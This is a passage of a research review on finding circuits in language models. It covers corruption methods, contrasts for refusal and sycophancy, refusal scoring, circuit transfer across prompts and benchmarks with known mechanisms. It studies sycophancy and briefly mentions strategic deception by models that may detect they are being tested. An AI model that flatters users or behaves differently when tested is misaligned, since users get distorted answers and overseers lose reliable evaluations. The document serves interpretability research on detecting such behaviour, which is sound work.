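Even when researchers know exactly how a network works, they may disagree about its circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that was compiled from a written program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit under this test, but it does count if researchers set the value to zero, because that destroys the position information. In name-copying, zeroing would likewise add the components that lead the model to predict a name at all, while substituting averages over similar sentences leaves them out.

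The method of corruption matters too. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the repeated name with adding random noise to its vector. Using the probability of the right name as the score, they found one of the three name mover heads with the swap and none with the noise. The noise also made a head that helps to detect repeated names look harmful. They suspect that noisy vectors push the model into states it never normally enters. The score also affected the results. With the name swap, they found two negative name movers using the logit difference but only one of them using probability.

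### What changes between a harmless and a harmful request

The prompts "How do I get rid of a wasp?" and "How do I get rid of a witness?" differ by one word, and a chat model should answer the first and refuse the second. But the second prompt is also about crime instead of insects, and about a person. The expected replies differ in form too, since the first is a list of steps and the second is a short apology in the first person. Patching between these prompts could find parts of the model that respond to any of these differences.

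Some side effects like these are unavoidable. A model refuses because of something in the prompt, so if it refuses only one prompt in a pair, the two prompts must differ in whatever caused the refusal.

Researchers often use much looser comparisons. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. One harmful instruction asks how to cheat in online exams, and one harmless instruction asks about the benefits of going to college. Averaging removes much of the variation within each set but keeps any difference between the sets, including subject matter. In their validation and test data, the researchers also dropped harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. Harmfulness and refusal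 go together in the remaining prompts, so these prompts alone can't be used to separate the two.

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons mainly capture differences in content. For refusal, they ran the same harmful request twice, once with an added instruction to comply. This controls for topic, but the search may now find parts of the model that respond to the added instruction.

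Comparison prompts for sycophancy have a similar problem. Changing "I'm fairly sure it's Istanbul" to "I'm fairly sure it's Ankara" changes the user's opinion and also makes it correct. A part of the model that tracks whether the claim is true will differ between the two runs, and so will a part that tracks what the user wants to hear.

### Scoring a whole reply

The answer in name-copying is a single token, but a refusal can take several sentences. The cheapest substitute is the first token. Arditi and colleagues list the tokens that usually open a given model's refusals, add up their probabilities to get P, and take the log-odds:

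score = log(P / (1 − P))

For Llama 3 models the list contains only "I", as in "I cannot". The score is 0 when P is 50% and about 4.6 when P is 99%.

The first word of a reply can distinguish refusals from other replies very well. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, collected 36,680 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. "I" opened 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of the other replies. However, they had labelled the refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which begin with "I", so the labelling method accounts for some of this agreement. Because only a tenth of the replies were refusals, even that 1.7% meant that about 13% of the replies that opened with "I" weren't refusals.

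The format of the question can greatly change the score. For multiple-choice questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, telling it to reply with only a letter cut the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. The model did then answer, so the low score was correct, but it doesn't show whether the model had become willing to help or just had no room to refuse in a single letter. An earlier paper, *My Answer is C* (2024), compared first-token probabilities with the answers that models went on to write to multiple-choice questions. It found that the first token heavily misrepresented those answers, and warned against relying on it where refusals are likely.

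Arditi and colleagues apply phrase matching to the whole reply, counting it as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They give examples of replies that this misclassifies. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a modified model replied that it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. This didn't count as a refusal because it contained none of the phrases. Another reply opened with a standard refusal, and so was counted as one, but then supplied what the user had asked for. The researchers therefore added a second score, from a model trained to recognise harmful content.

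The accuracy of phrase matching varies widely. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares it with hand-made labels for replies to 50 harmful instructions. Phrase matching was right 68% of the time overall but caught only 36% of the refusals, while a classifier model caught 84%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another on some replies, and phrase matching gave the same label as they did on 90.0% of those. A judge model called WildGuard did so on 96.3%. The replies the annotators disagreed on tended to comply in part, like the lock instructions with a missing step, and WildGuard classified these as refusals.

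Judge models also differ in what they measure. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a classifier for harmful content can help show whether an attack on a model has succeeded, but is unsuitable for counting needless refusals of harmless questions. A refusal to explain how to boil an egg, for example, contains no harmful content for the classifier to detect.

Judges are hard to use in the search for a circuit because they classify finished text, while the search has to compare hundreds of thousands of connections and needs a number that responds to small internal changes. A common compromise is to search with a score based on token probabilities and then check the replies with a judge, although the two methods can give conflicting results.

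### The circuits before and after the refusal direction

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu built circuits for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using several contrasts and scores. They started from directions that change each behaviour when used for steering, and wanted to know whether steering works through the computation the model uses on its own.

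For a direction v of length 1 and a residual-stream vector h, the direction's value is z = v · h. The researchers split the model at the layer where they measured z. The circuit before the direction consists of earlier edges that produce z, and the circuit after it consists of later edges that carry a change in z to the reply. To find these circuits, they estimated the importance of every edge from gradients, which is much faster than patching each edge. They called a circuit faithful if F, the share of the clean-to-corrupted difference that it recovered, was at least 85%.

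For the circuit before the refusal direction, the clean run used an ordinary harmful prompt, and the corrupted run used the same prompt with the direction removed at every layer. The score was the direction's value at layer 15, summed over the prompt's tokens. A connected circuit of 699 edges, or 0.268% of the 260,956 candidates, had F = 98.8% and N = 93.9%.

Both runs used the same words, so the search couldn't pick up a change of topic. Topic could still affect the result through the direction itself, which came from harmful and harmless prompts. The circuit shows which edges can rebuild the direction's value after an intervention has removed it. It doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request, because the model read the same one in both runs.

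The researchers then tested how much of the effect on refusal depends on this one value. They ablated the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, a larger set than the connected circuit, and the log-odds of a refusal opening fell from 4.943 to −9.734. Ablating random sets of the same size left them between 4.55 and 4.70. With the 3,000 edges still ablated, the researchers restored only the direction's value at layer 15, at every token of the prompt. The log-odds rose to 4.099, so the share of the loss recovered was

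(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%.

Almost all the damage to this score therefore passed through one number per token.

The same experiment shows a weakness of the first-token score. Log-odds of −9.734 correspond to a probability of about 0.006% that the reply opens like a refusal. But when the model wrote full replies with those edges ablated, WildGuard labelled 20.3% of them refusals, compared with 93.8% without the ablation. An average can hide a few prompts where the score stayed high, and a model can refuse without its usual opening. The 94.2% applies only to the first-token score, since the researchers didn't repeat the restoration test on full replies.

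To study the circuit after the refusal direction, the researchers compared a run steered away from refusal with an unsteered one. Two freely generated replies soon diverge, so comparing them token by token is meaningless. The researchers instead gave both runs the same partial reply and compared the most likely next token in each. Where these tokens differed, they used the logit difference between the two tokens as the score.

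A circuit of 8,000 edges had F = 87.1% and N = 99.7% on this score. In full replies, steering cut the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. When steering could act only through the circuit, it cut the rate to 9.4%, and when the researchers blocked the circuit, steering had no effect.

Splitting the search at the direction also gave a smaller circuit for refusal as a whole. The researchers joined the 699 edges to 10,000 later edges found separately and reached F = 85.6% on the first-token score. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connected edges to do about as well. But the joined circuit passes on the whole layer-15 state, so this result doesn't mean the direction's value is enough by itself.

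### Steered and instructed sycophancy

For sycophancy, the researchers compared runs in which they instructed the model to be sycophantic with runs in which they instructed it not to be. They used two directions, one from the end of the prompt at layer 15 and one averaged over the reply at layer 20. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the sycophancy of full replies from 0 to 100.

The table compares their main circuits for both behaviours. All are connected except possibly the last two, which the paper describes only as circuits from the instructions to the output.

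| Behaviour | Difference between the runs | Score | Edges | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Direction removed | Direction's value in the prompt | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal | Steering on or off | Next-token preferences | 8,000 | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy | Steering on or off | Next-token preferences | 2,998 | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy | Direction's value swapped | Direction's value in the prompt | 16,451 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
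| Sycophancy | Direction's value swapped | Direction's value in the reply | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy | Opposite instructions | Preference between two stored answers | 9,776 | 16.9% | 101.1% |
| Sycophancy | Opposite instructions | Preference between two stored answers | 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% |

Steering again has a compact circuit. Full steering lowered the average sycophancy rating from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through only the circuit's 2,998 edges lowered it to 39.4. The circuits upstream of the directions are much larger than the one for refusal, and the one for the reply direction never reached 85%. Sets of only 3,000 edges could rebuild either value, but many of those edges were right next to the target and didn't form complete paths from the input.

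In the last two rows, the contrast comes from different instructions rather than from intervening on a direction. The score is how much more probability the model assigns to a stored sycophantic answer than to a stored normal one. The 9,776-edge circuit is necessary for the sycophantic behaviour but far from sufficient. Removing it lowered the sycophancy rating from about 82 to 20, but keeping only that circuit gave a rating of 27.

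The circuit with 99,979 edges did much better. On its own, it produced a rating of 75.1, compared with 80.5 for the full model and 22.8 under the opposite instruction. These ratings give an F of about 91%, above the 85% threshold. On the stored answers, the same circuit scored 76.8%, below the threshold.

The researchers also measured how much of the difference caused by the instructions the reply direction explains. They ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced parts of its layer-20 state with values from the run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the value along this direction removed 29.7% of the shift towards the sycophantic answer. Replacing everything except that value removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. These are separate interventions, so the percentages needn't add up. The remaining fifth of the shift presumably reaches the output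 through the tokens of the prompt, which this test did not change.

So the direction can control sycophancy without accounting for most of it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that the circuit that carries a steering intervention need not be the one that normally produces the behaviour. An analysis of steering circuits can correctly describe how the added direction takes effect, but those circuits start at the layer where the researchers add it, so they can't include whatever earlier computation leads the model to flatter someone. For refusal, the restoration test gives some reason to think that the direction's value also matters in the unmodified model, but the evidence for sycophancy is much weaker.

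These comparisons are limited because the researchers studied only one model, and edge counts for circuits with different targets aren't strictly comparable. The sycophancy they call natural also came from explicit instructions, and a model told to flatter may work differently from one that gives in when a user sounds confident.

### When the comparison text doesn't match

*CircuitSteer* contains a more direct test of how the comparison affects the result. Saadatinia and colleagues define a circuit differently. Its nodes are sparse autoencoder features, and an edge joins two features in successive analysed layers if they are active on the same input and their directions are similar. The method doesn't establish that one feature causes the other. Each edge gets the score

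S = (share of target prompts with the edge) − (share of comparison prompts with the edge),

and the method keeps the 30 highest-scoring edges.

The main part of the test, run on the small model Gemma-2-2B, kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the comparison text. It measured how many edges each new circuit shared with the original, as a fraction of all edges in either circuit, and how much steering with each circuit reduced the behaviour.

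| Comparison text | Sycophancy: shared edges | Sycophancy: reduction | Toxicity: shared edges | Toxicity: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.070 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.200 | 0.014 | 0.818 | 0.191 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.364 | 0.170 |
| General web text | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.118 |

Using unrelated text as the comparison prompts changed most of the edges for toxic language, but steering still worked. None of the edges for sycophancy remained, and steering had no effect.

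Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the unrelated texts weren't. Suppose an edge responds to lettered answer options and is active on 90% of multiple-choice prompts, sycophantic or not, but on only 5% of Wikipedia text. It would score 0.85 when compared with Wikipedia. An edge that tracks sycophancy might be active on 30% of the target prompts and 10% of everything else, and score 0.20. Only 30 places are available, so edges that respond to the format would take them instead. The format edge would score zero if the comparison prompts were other multiple-choice questions.

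The mismatch in format can't explain the second row of the table, where the comparison text was of the same kind as the original. Only a fifth of the edges were the same, and the reduction in sycophancy shrank from 0.070 to 0.014. When the researchers instead redrew both the target and the comparison prompts at random, the circuits again shared only about a fifth of their edges with the original circuit, but the reduction was 0.073. Circuits that share this few edges with the original circuit can therefore reduce sycophancy about as much as it does, or far less.

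## Whether one circuit covers a task across prompts

One reason to expect refusal, sycophancy and deception to be hard targets is that they appear across very different prompts. When Saadatinia and colleagues redrew their sycophancy prompts at random, the new circuits shared only about a fifth of their edges with the original, which seems to support this. But circuits for algorithmic tasks, such as name-copying, often change from one prompt to the next too, so results like this may not count against these behaviours in particular.

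### Name-copying in other words

The first sign that one circuit might not cover a task across prompts came from *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for ordinary sentences on which the name-copying circuit behaves least like the whole of GPT-2 small. They paired each of 1,000 clean sentences with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on its own and measured the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the full model's. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

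The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst sentences involved a romantic gift, such as a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers guess that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The test was harsher than usual, because the corrupted sentence could also mention a different object and place. But a second circuit, for "greater-than" (completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year), held up better under the same test. Its divergence never exceeded 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

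*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate name-copying circuit for every prompt. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. When a head attends from one token to another, the method splits the residual stream at those tokens into what each earlier component wrote, then splits each contribution into the directions that the head reads. It removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention falls below a threshold. It adds the components that wrote those pieces to the circuit and continues the search from them. The method doesn't trace why an MLP layer wrote what it did, so the circuits leave out part of the computation. But it needs no comparison prompt, so the choice of comparison can't explain why the circuits differ.

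The researchers used 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the circuits clustered by wording instead. When they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model, the circuits clustered first by name order and then by language.

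The same name mover head appears in both of GPT-2's clusters, but it responds to different information in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". That signal doesn't help when the answer is the first name, and the head then relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. These labels are only suggestive, since just 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small got a label that fitted their strongest examples reliably better than random text.

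Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They ranked edges separately for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting circuits. Their tasks were name-copying, greater-than and subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" after "The book on the table" and "are" after "The books on the table"). In both models they tested, different prompt templates activated different circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates split into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges.

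People can phrase a task in unlimited ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for it. They also doubt that adjusting a circuit will reliably control behaviour on untested wordings. In one example, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs in another when patched. They wondered whether models trained to have very few non-zero weights would merge the separate circuits for different templates of a task. Overlap between the templates' circuits rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between the circuits for unrelated tasks, so the rise is weak evidence of a single shared algorithm.

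Some variation between prompts comes from the scoring formula. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the clean-to-corrupted difference, which can be almost zero on a single prompt. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit misses it by 0.2, the error is 20 times the effect being measured, even though the circuit's output is close to the model's. Wu and colleagues found a sentence with an error that large and regard such cases as mostly harmless. They don't explain the differences between templates this way, because those are differences in which edges the circuits contain.

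### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. Suppose a model sends some information along two parallel edges, P and Q, and either one is enough for the task. A search that deletes edges one at a time will first delete whichever matters slightly less on its sample of prompts, and must then keep the other. One sample leaves P in the circuit and another leaves Q, but both circuits work on both samples.

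To tell this apart from a real difference in mechanism, researchers can use a transfer test. They find one circuit on prompts of kind i and another on prompts of kind j, and compare how well both work on j:

shortfall(i → j) = score(circuit j on prompts j) − score(circuit i on prompts j)

If the shortfall is close to zero, circuit i works about as well on j as j's own circuit does, even if the two share few edges.

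*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this idea to a copying task in five Pythia models. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The paper keeps this rule fixed and varies only how common the words are in the model's training data. It uses four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three samples of each, and extracts 75 circuits across the five models.

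In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share just over half their edges. Two circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the variation is unrelated to word frequency and is not evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

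The transfer test supports the same conclusion. The researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 in the band where the search had found them and by 0.733 in the others, so about 97% of the benefit carried over. The smallest model had the lowest figure, 81%.

The circuits also share a core, if the core includes edges found in most conditions rather than all of them. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, as would be expected if each search kept a different selection of parallel routes. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

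The researchers also tested the models without using the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a run with words in one frequency band into a run with words in another. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the first run's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both runs used words from the same band.

To check that their test could detect a difference, the researchers built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained ten tiny transformers on prompts that began with a cue. One cue meant that the model should find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy whatever followed it. The other meant that it should look up that word in a memorised table and ignore the rest of the prompt. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but left table lookup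 intact, while disabling the MLP layers after the first layer did the reverse. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used two mechanisms.

The same procedure distinguished the two routes in all six models. Circuits for the same route had an overlap of 0.79 across samples and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different routes had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. Low overlap alone would have been a poor guide to the number of mechanisms, since an overlap of 0.37 occurred with one mechanism and 0.21 with two.

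The circuits in the main experiment are not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but those found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The experiment also provides little evidence about rewording, because changing word frequency is a mild change that doesn't alter the form of the prompt. A smaller repeat on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer, but it too varied word frequency.

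Conversely, two circuits that share a component don't necessarily share a mechanism. GPT-2's name mover head belongs to both clusters of circuits but receives different signals in each.

### Variants that don't transfer

Larger changes to the prompts do produce failures. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), Rai, Geva and Yao made 32 variants of four tasks by changing their complexity, grammar or subject matter. In name-copying, for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. In entity binding, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. They ran the transfer test in both directions on 136 pairs of variants across three models, and counted a failure only when the shortfall exceeded the noise in the scores.

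| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-copying | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

All four tasks have a known rule, yet fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. The one-way cases are ambiguous, since one mechanism might contain the other or the two might partly overlap. Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

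Overlap again predicted transfer only weakly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a model uses one mechanism for a whole dataset. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone. Those separate circuits failed badly on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The search on the mixture had put parts of two mechanisms into one graph. About 28% of that graph's edges were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

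They score every edge separately for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores and find a circuit for each cluster, so they don't have to assume that a dataset has only one circuit. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, and in four of these pairs the new circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, it wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right given these results.

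### Circuits that carry over

Whether a circuit looks stable also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks including name-copying and addition. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons. With one standard search method, parts that recurred in at least half the examples made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the parts were heads and layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

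The stable circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, largely because the circuits contained the same MLP layers. Neuron circuits were far more specific. The circuits found also depended heavily on the search method. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who uses large enough parts can therefore find one circuit that covers a whole task, but that circuit may cover several other tasks too.

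Neuron circuits can still generalise. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb. The researchers found the circuit using only phrases like "The key to the cabinet" and then tested it on other kinds of sentence.

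To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the researchers replaced its values with those from a matching sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse, and measured how far the choice of verb shifted. On the original type of phrase, this produced 83% of the shift caused by changing the subject itself. It produced between 78% and 89% on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 80 examples from Wikipedia. The circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb. They chose and pruned the neurons partly by hand, and they don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, because other parts of the model carry some of the same information.

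This result is much more encouraging than that of Wu and colleagues, who found almost no overlap on the same task. The models differ, which may explain some of the contrast. But Wu and colleagues mostly compared lists of edges, whereas Yao and colleagues tested whether a fixed set of parts still worked on new sentences, and these measurements can easily disagree.

In arithmetic, a model's failure to reuse a circuit across prompt formats can help predict its mistakes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian. For each model, the paper identified the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to its answers with digits. These units overlapped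 most with the corresponding set for English, then Spanish, then Italian, the same order as the accuracies.

The same pattern appeared in individual problems. The model almost always got a worded problem wrong when the digit circuit contributed little to it. It was more likely to be right when the circuit contributed a lot, though it still often failed. The circuit's contribution therefore predicts failure better than success, and the model's uncertainty about its next token was at least as good a predictor in the one model where the researchers compared them. The units also show where the model computes the answer, but not what algorithm it uses. Still, low overlap here went with a real difference in performance, unlike the low overlap between circuits for rare and common words.

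### What a transfer test takes for granted

Variation across prompts is therefore a difference of degree between these behaviors and algorithmic tasks. Circuits for algorithmic tasks also change with the order of two names or the position of an object in a list, and some of these changes reflect different mechanisms. Circuits for sycophancy can be more alike than their low overlap suggests. The ones that Saadatinia and colleagues found on redrawn prompts reduced sycophancy about as much as the original did. Requests that a model refuses probably vary more than sentences about John and Mary, so their circuits probably vary more too.

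Testing whether a circuit transfers from one set of prompts to another only makes sense if both sets pose the same task. This is easy to establish for arithmetic, because "2 + 5" and "two plus five" have the same answer. If a circuit works on the first and fails on the second, the model must be handling the two formats differently.

Suppose instead that a researcher finds a refusal circuit using requests for help with a burglary, then tests it on requests for tomorrow's lottery numbers. The model answers both sets with "I can't help with that", but the circuit fails on the second. This failure has two possible explanations, and the transfer score would be the same under both. The model may have two mechanisms for refusal, and there may well be several kinds of refusal, as there may be of sycophancy. Or the second set may contain no refusals in the relevant sense, because the model doesn't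 know the numbers.

A successful transfer can also mislead. A circuit found on flattering agreement might work perfectly on sincere agreement because it produces the word "Yes", which both have in common. Ruling this out requires prompts on which a sycophancy circuit should fail. In the experiment with two cues, the researchers could supply such prompts because they had trained the models themselves and checked the two routes by disabling them. For sycophancy, researchers have to collect cases where the model agrees because it represents the user's claim as true, and that requires evidence about what the model represents as true. Asking each question from both sides provides some of this evidence, but it provides less for deception, where the model may detect that it is being tested.

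Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Researchers would then not need to decide in advance which prompts belong together, and the clustering method of Rai and colleagues is a step towards this. But the definition would also make "sycophancy has one circuit" true by definition, because a flattering reply that used a different circuit would count as a different task. Someone would also still have to judge whether, in each group of prompts, the model was flattering the user or just making a mistake.

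## Checking a circuit claim when the true mechanism is unknown

Faithfulness scores and transfer tests compare a circuit with the model's behavior. Researchers would also like to compare it with the mechanism that produces that behavior, but an ordinary trained network comes with no record of its mechanisms. They often call this a lack of "ground truth", a phrase with at least three meanings.

### Outputs, labels and mechanisms

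Ground truth can mean the correct output, such as "Mary" in the name-copying sentence. It can also mean the correct label for whether a reply is an example of the behaviour under study, or the real mechanism, which is the computation inside the network that produced the reply.

In an algorithmic task, knowing the correct output is enough to label a model's response, but it isn't enough when the behaviour is defined by intent. If a model says the capital of Turkey is Istanbul, we can check that this is wrong, but we can't tell from that whether the model was lying.

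| Case | Correct output | Correct label | Real mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network built from a program | Known | Known | Known |
| Modular addition | Known | Known | Disputed |
| Name-copying in GPT-2 small | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Refusal | No single answer | Usually clear from request and reply | Unknown |
| Sycophancy | Known for factual questions | Needs replies to other prompts | Unknown |
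| Strategic deception | Known for factual questions | Depends on the model's beliefs and aims | Unknown |

People have sometimes treated the 26-head name-copying circuit as the correct answer when testing new search methods. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that nobody can guarantee GPT-2 really uses this circuit. If a new method leaves out one of the 26 heads, the method may have missed it, or Wang and colleagues may have been wrong to include it.

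### Networks built to follow a program

One way around this is to build a network whose mechanism is known from the start. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Its programming language has two main kinds of instruction. The compiler turns those that change the value at each position separately into MLP layers, and those that select positions and average their values into attention heads.

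One program computes the running fraction of "x" characters, as does the compiled network that Miller and colleagues examined. An MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these values over the positions so far. On the input "xacx", the MLP layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1, and the head outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, so researchers know what each part does.

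Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers still got almost every answer right, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, while the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program it was compiled from therefore no longer described the network exactly.

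InterpBench instead trains new transformers to follow a given program internally. The training works like this:

1. Assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer, and leave some components unassigned.
2. Run the program on one input, but replace one step's value with its value from another input. Make the matching swap in the transformer.
3. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.
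4. Swap the value of an unassigned component in the same way, and penalise the transformer if this makes its answer wrong.
5. Train it to give the right answer without any swaps as well.

An earlier version of the method had no step 4. Networks trained that way passed the other tests, but their unassigned components still affected the answer, so the program described only part of what the networks did.

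The collection has 86 transformers with known mechanisms, including one that follows a simplified version of the name-copying circuit. However, when Gupta and colleagues replaced components outside the intended circuits with average values, the output hardly changed, but setting them to zero did change it. They suggest that the intended circuits may not describe the networks entirely accurately, although researchers already considered zeroing unreliable.

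### What search methods recover

Gupta and colleagues compared automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. A method that patches edges and deletes the unimportant ones clearly beat one that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found the two about equally good, so testing on networks with known mechanisms revealed a difference that had been hard to see.

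*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a similar test on a network trained to follow a known name-copying circuit. Each method scores every edge, and the benchmark measures recovery as the chance that an edge from the real circuit scores higher than an edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. GPT-2 has no known circuit, so there the benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, with 0 as the best score.

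| Method | Recovery of the known circuit | Distance from perfect faithfulness in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the effect of patching from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaging gradients over several steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Comparing what one part writes with what the next reads | 0.71 | 0.42 |

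Patching every edge separately gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, but it did worse than random scores at recovering the known circuit in another network. So a method can be excellent by faithfulness, the measure available for GPT-2, and still be poor at recovering a known mechanism. The table doesn't prove that faithfulness is misleading, because the two results come from different networks. Mueller and colleagues also mention that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

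Later work has extended these benchmarks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition in which entrants did well by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what each part of a circuit does, whereas earlier benchmarks tested only whether methods could locate the parts.

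Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. A method that fails on a tiny network built for one task is unlikely to work on a chat model. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on a chat model, because a chat model does many things at once and nobody wrote the program for any of them.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can disagree about a network's mechanism even when the network is tiny and they have a complete list of its inputs. In the "clock" algorithm for modular addition, a network adds angles on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The standard one seemed to use the clock. The other had constant attention, meaning that its attention weights didn't depend on the input, and seemed to use a different algorithm, which they named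 the "pizza".

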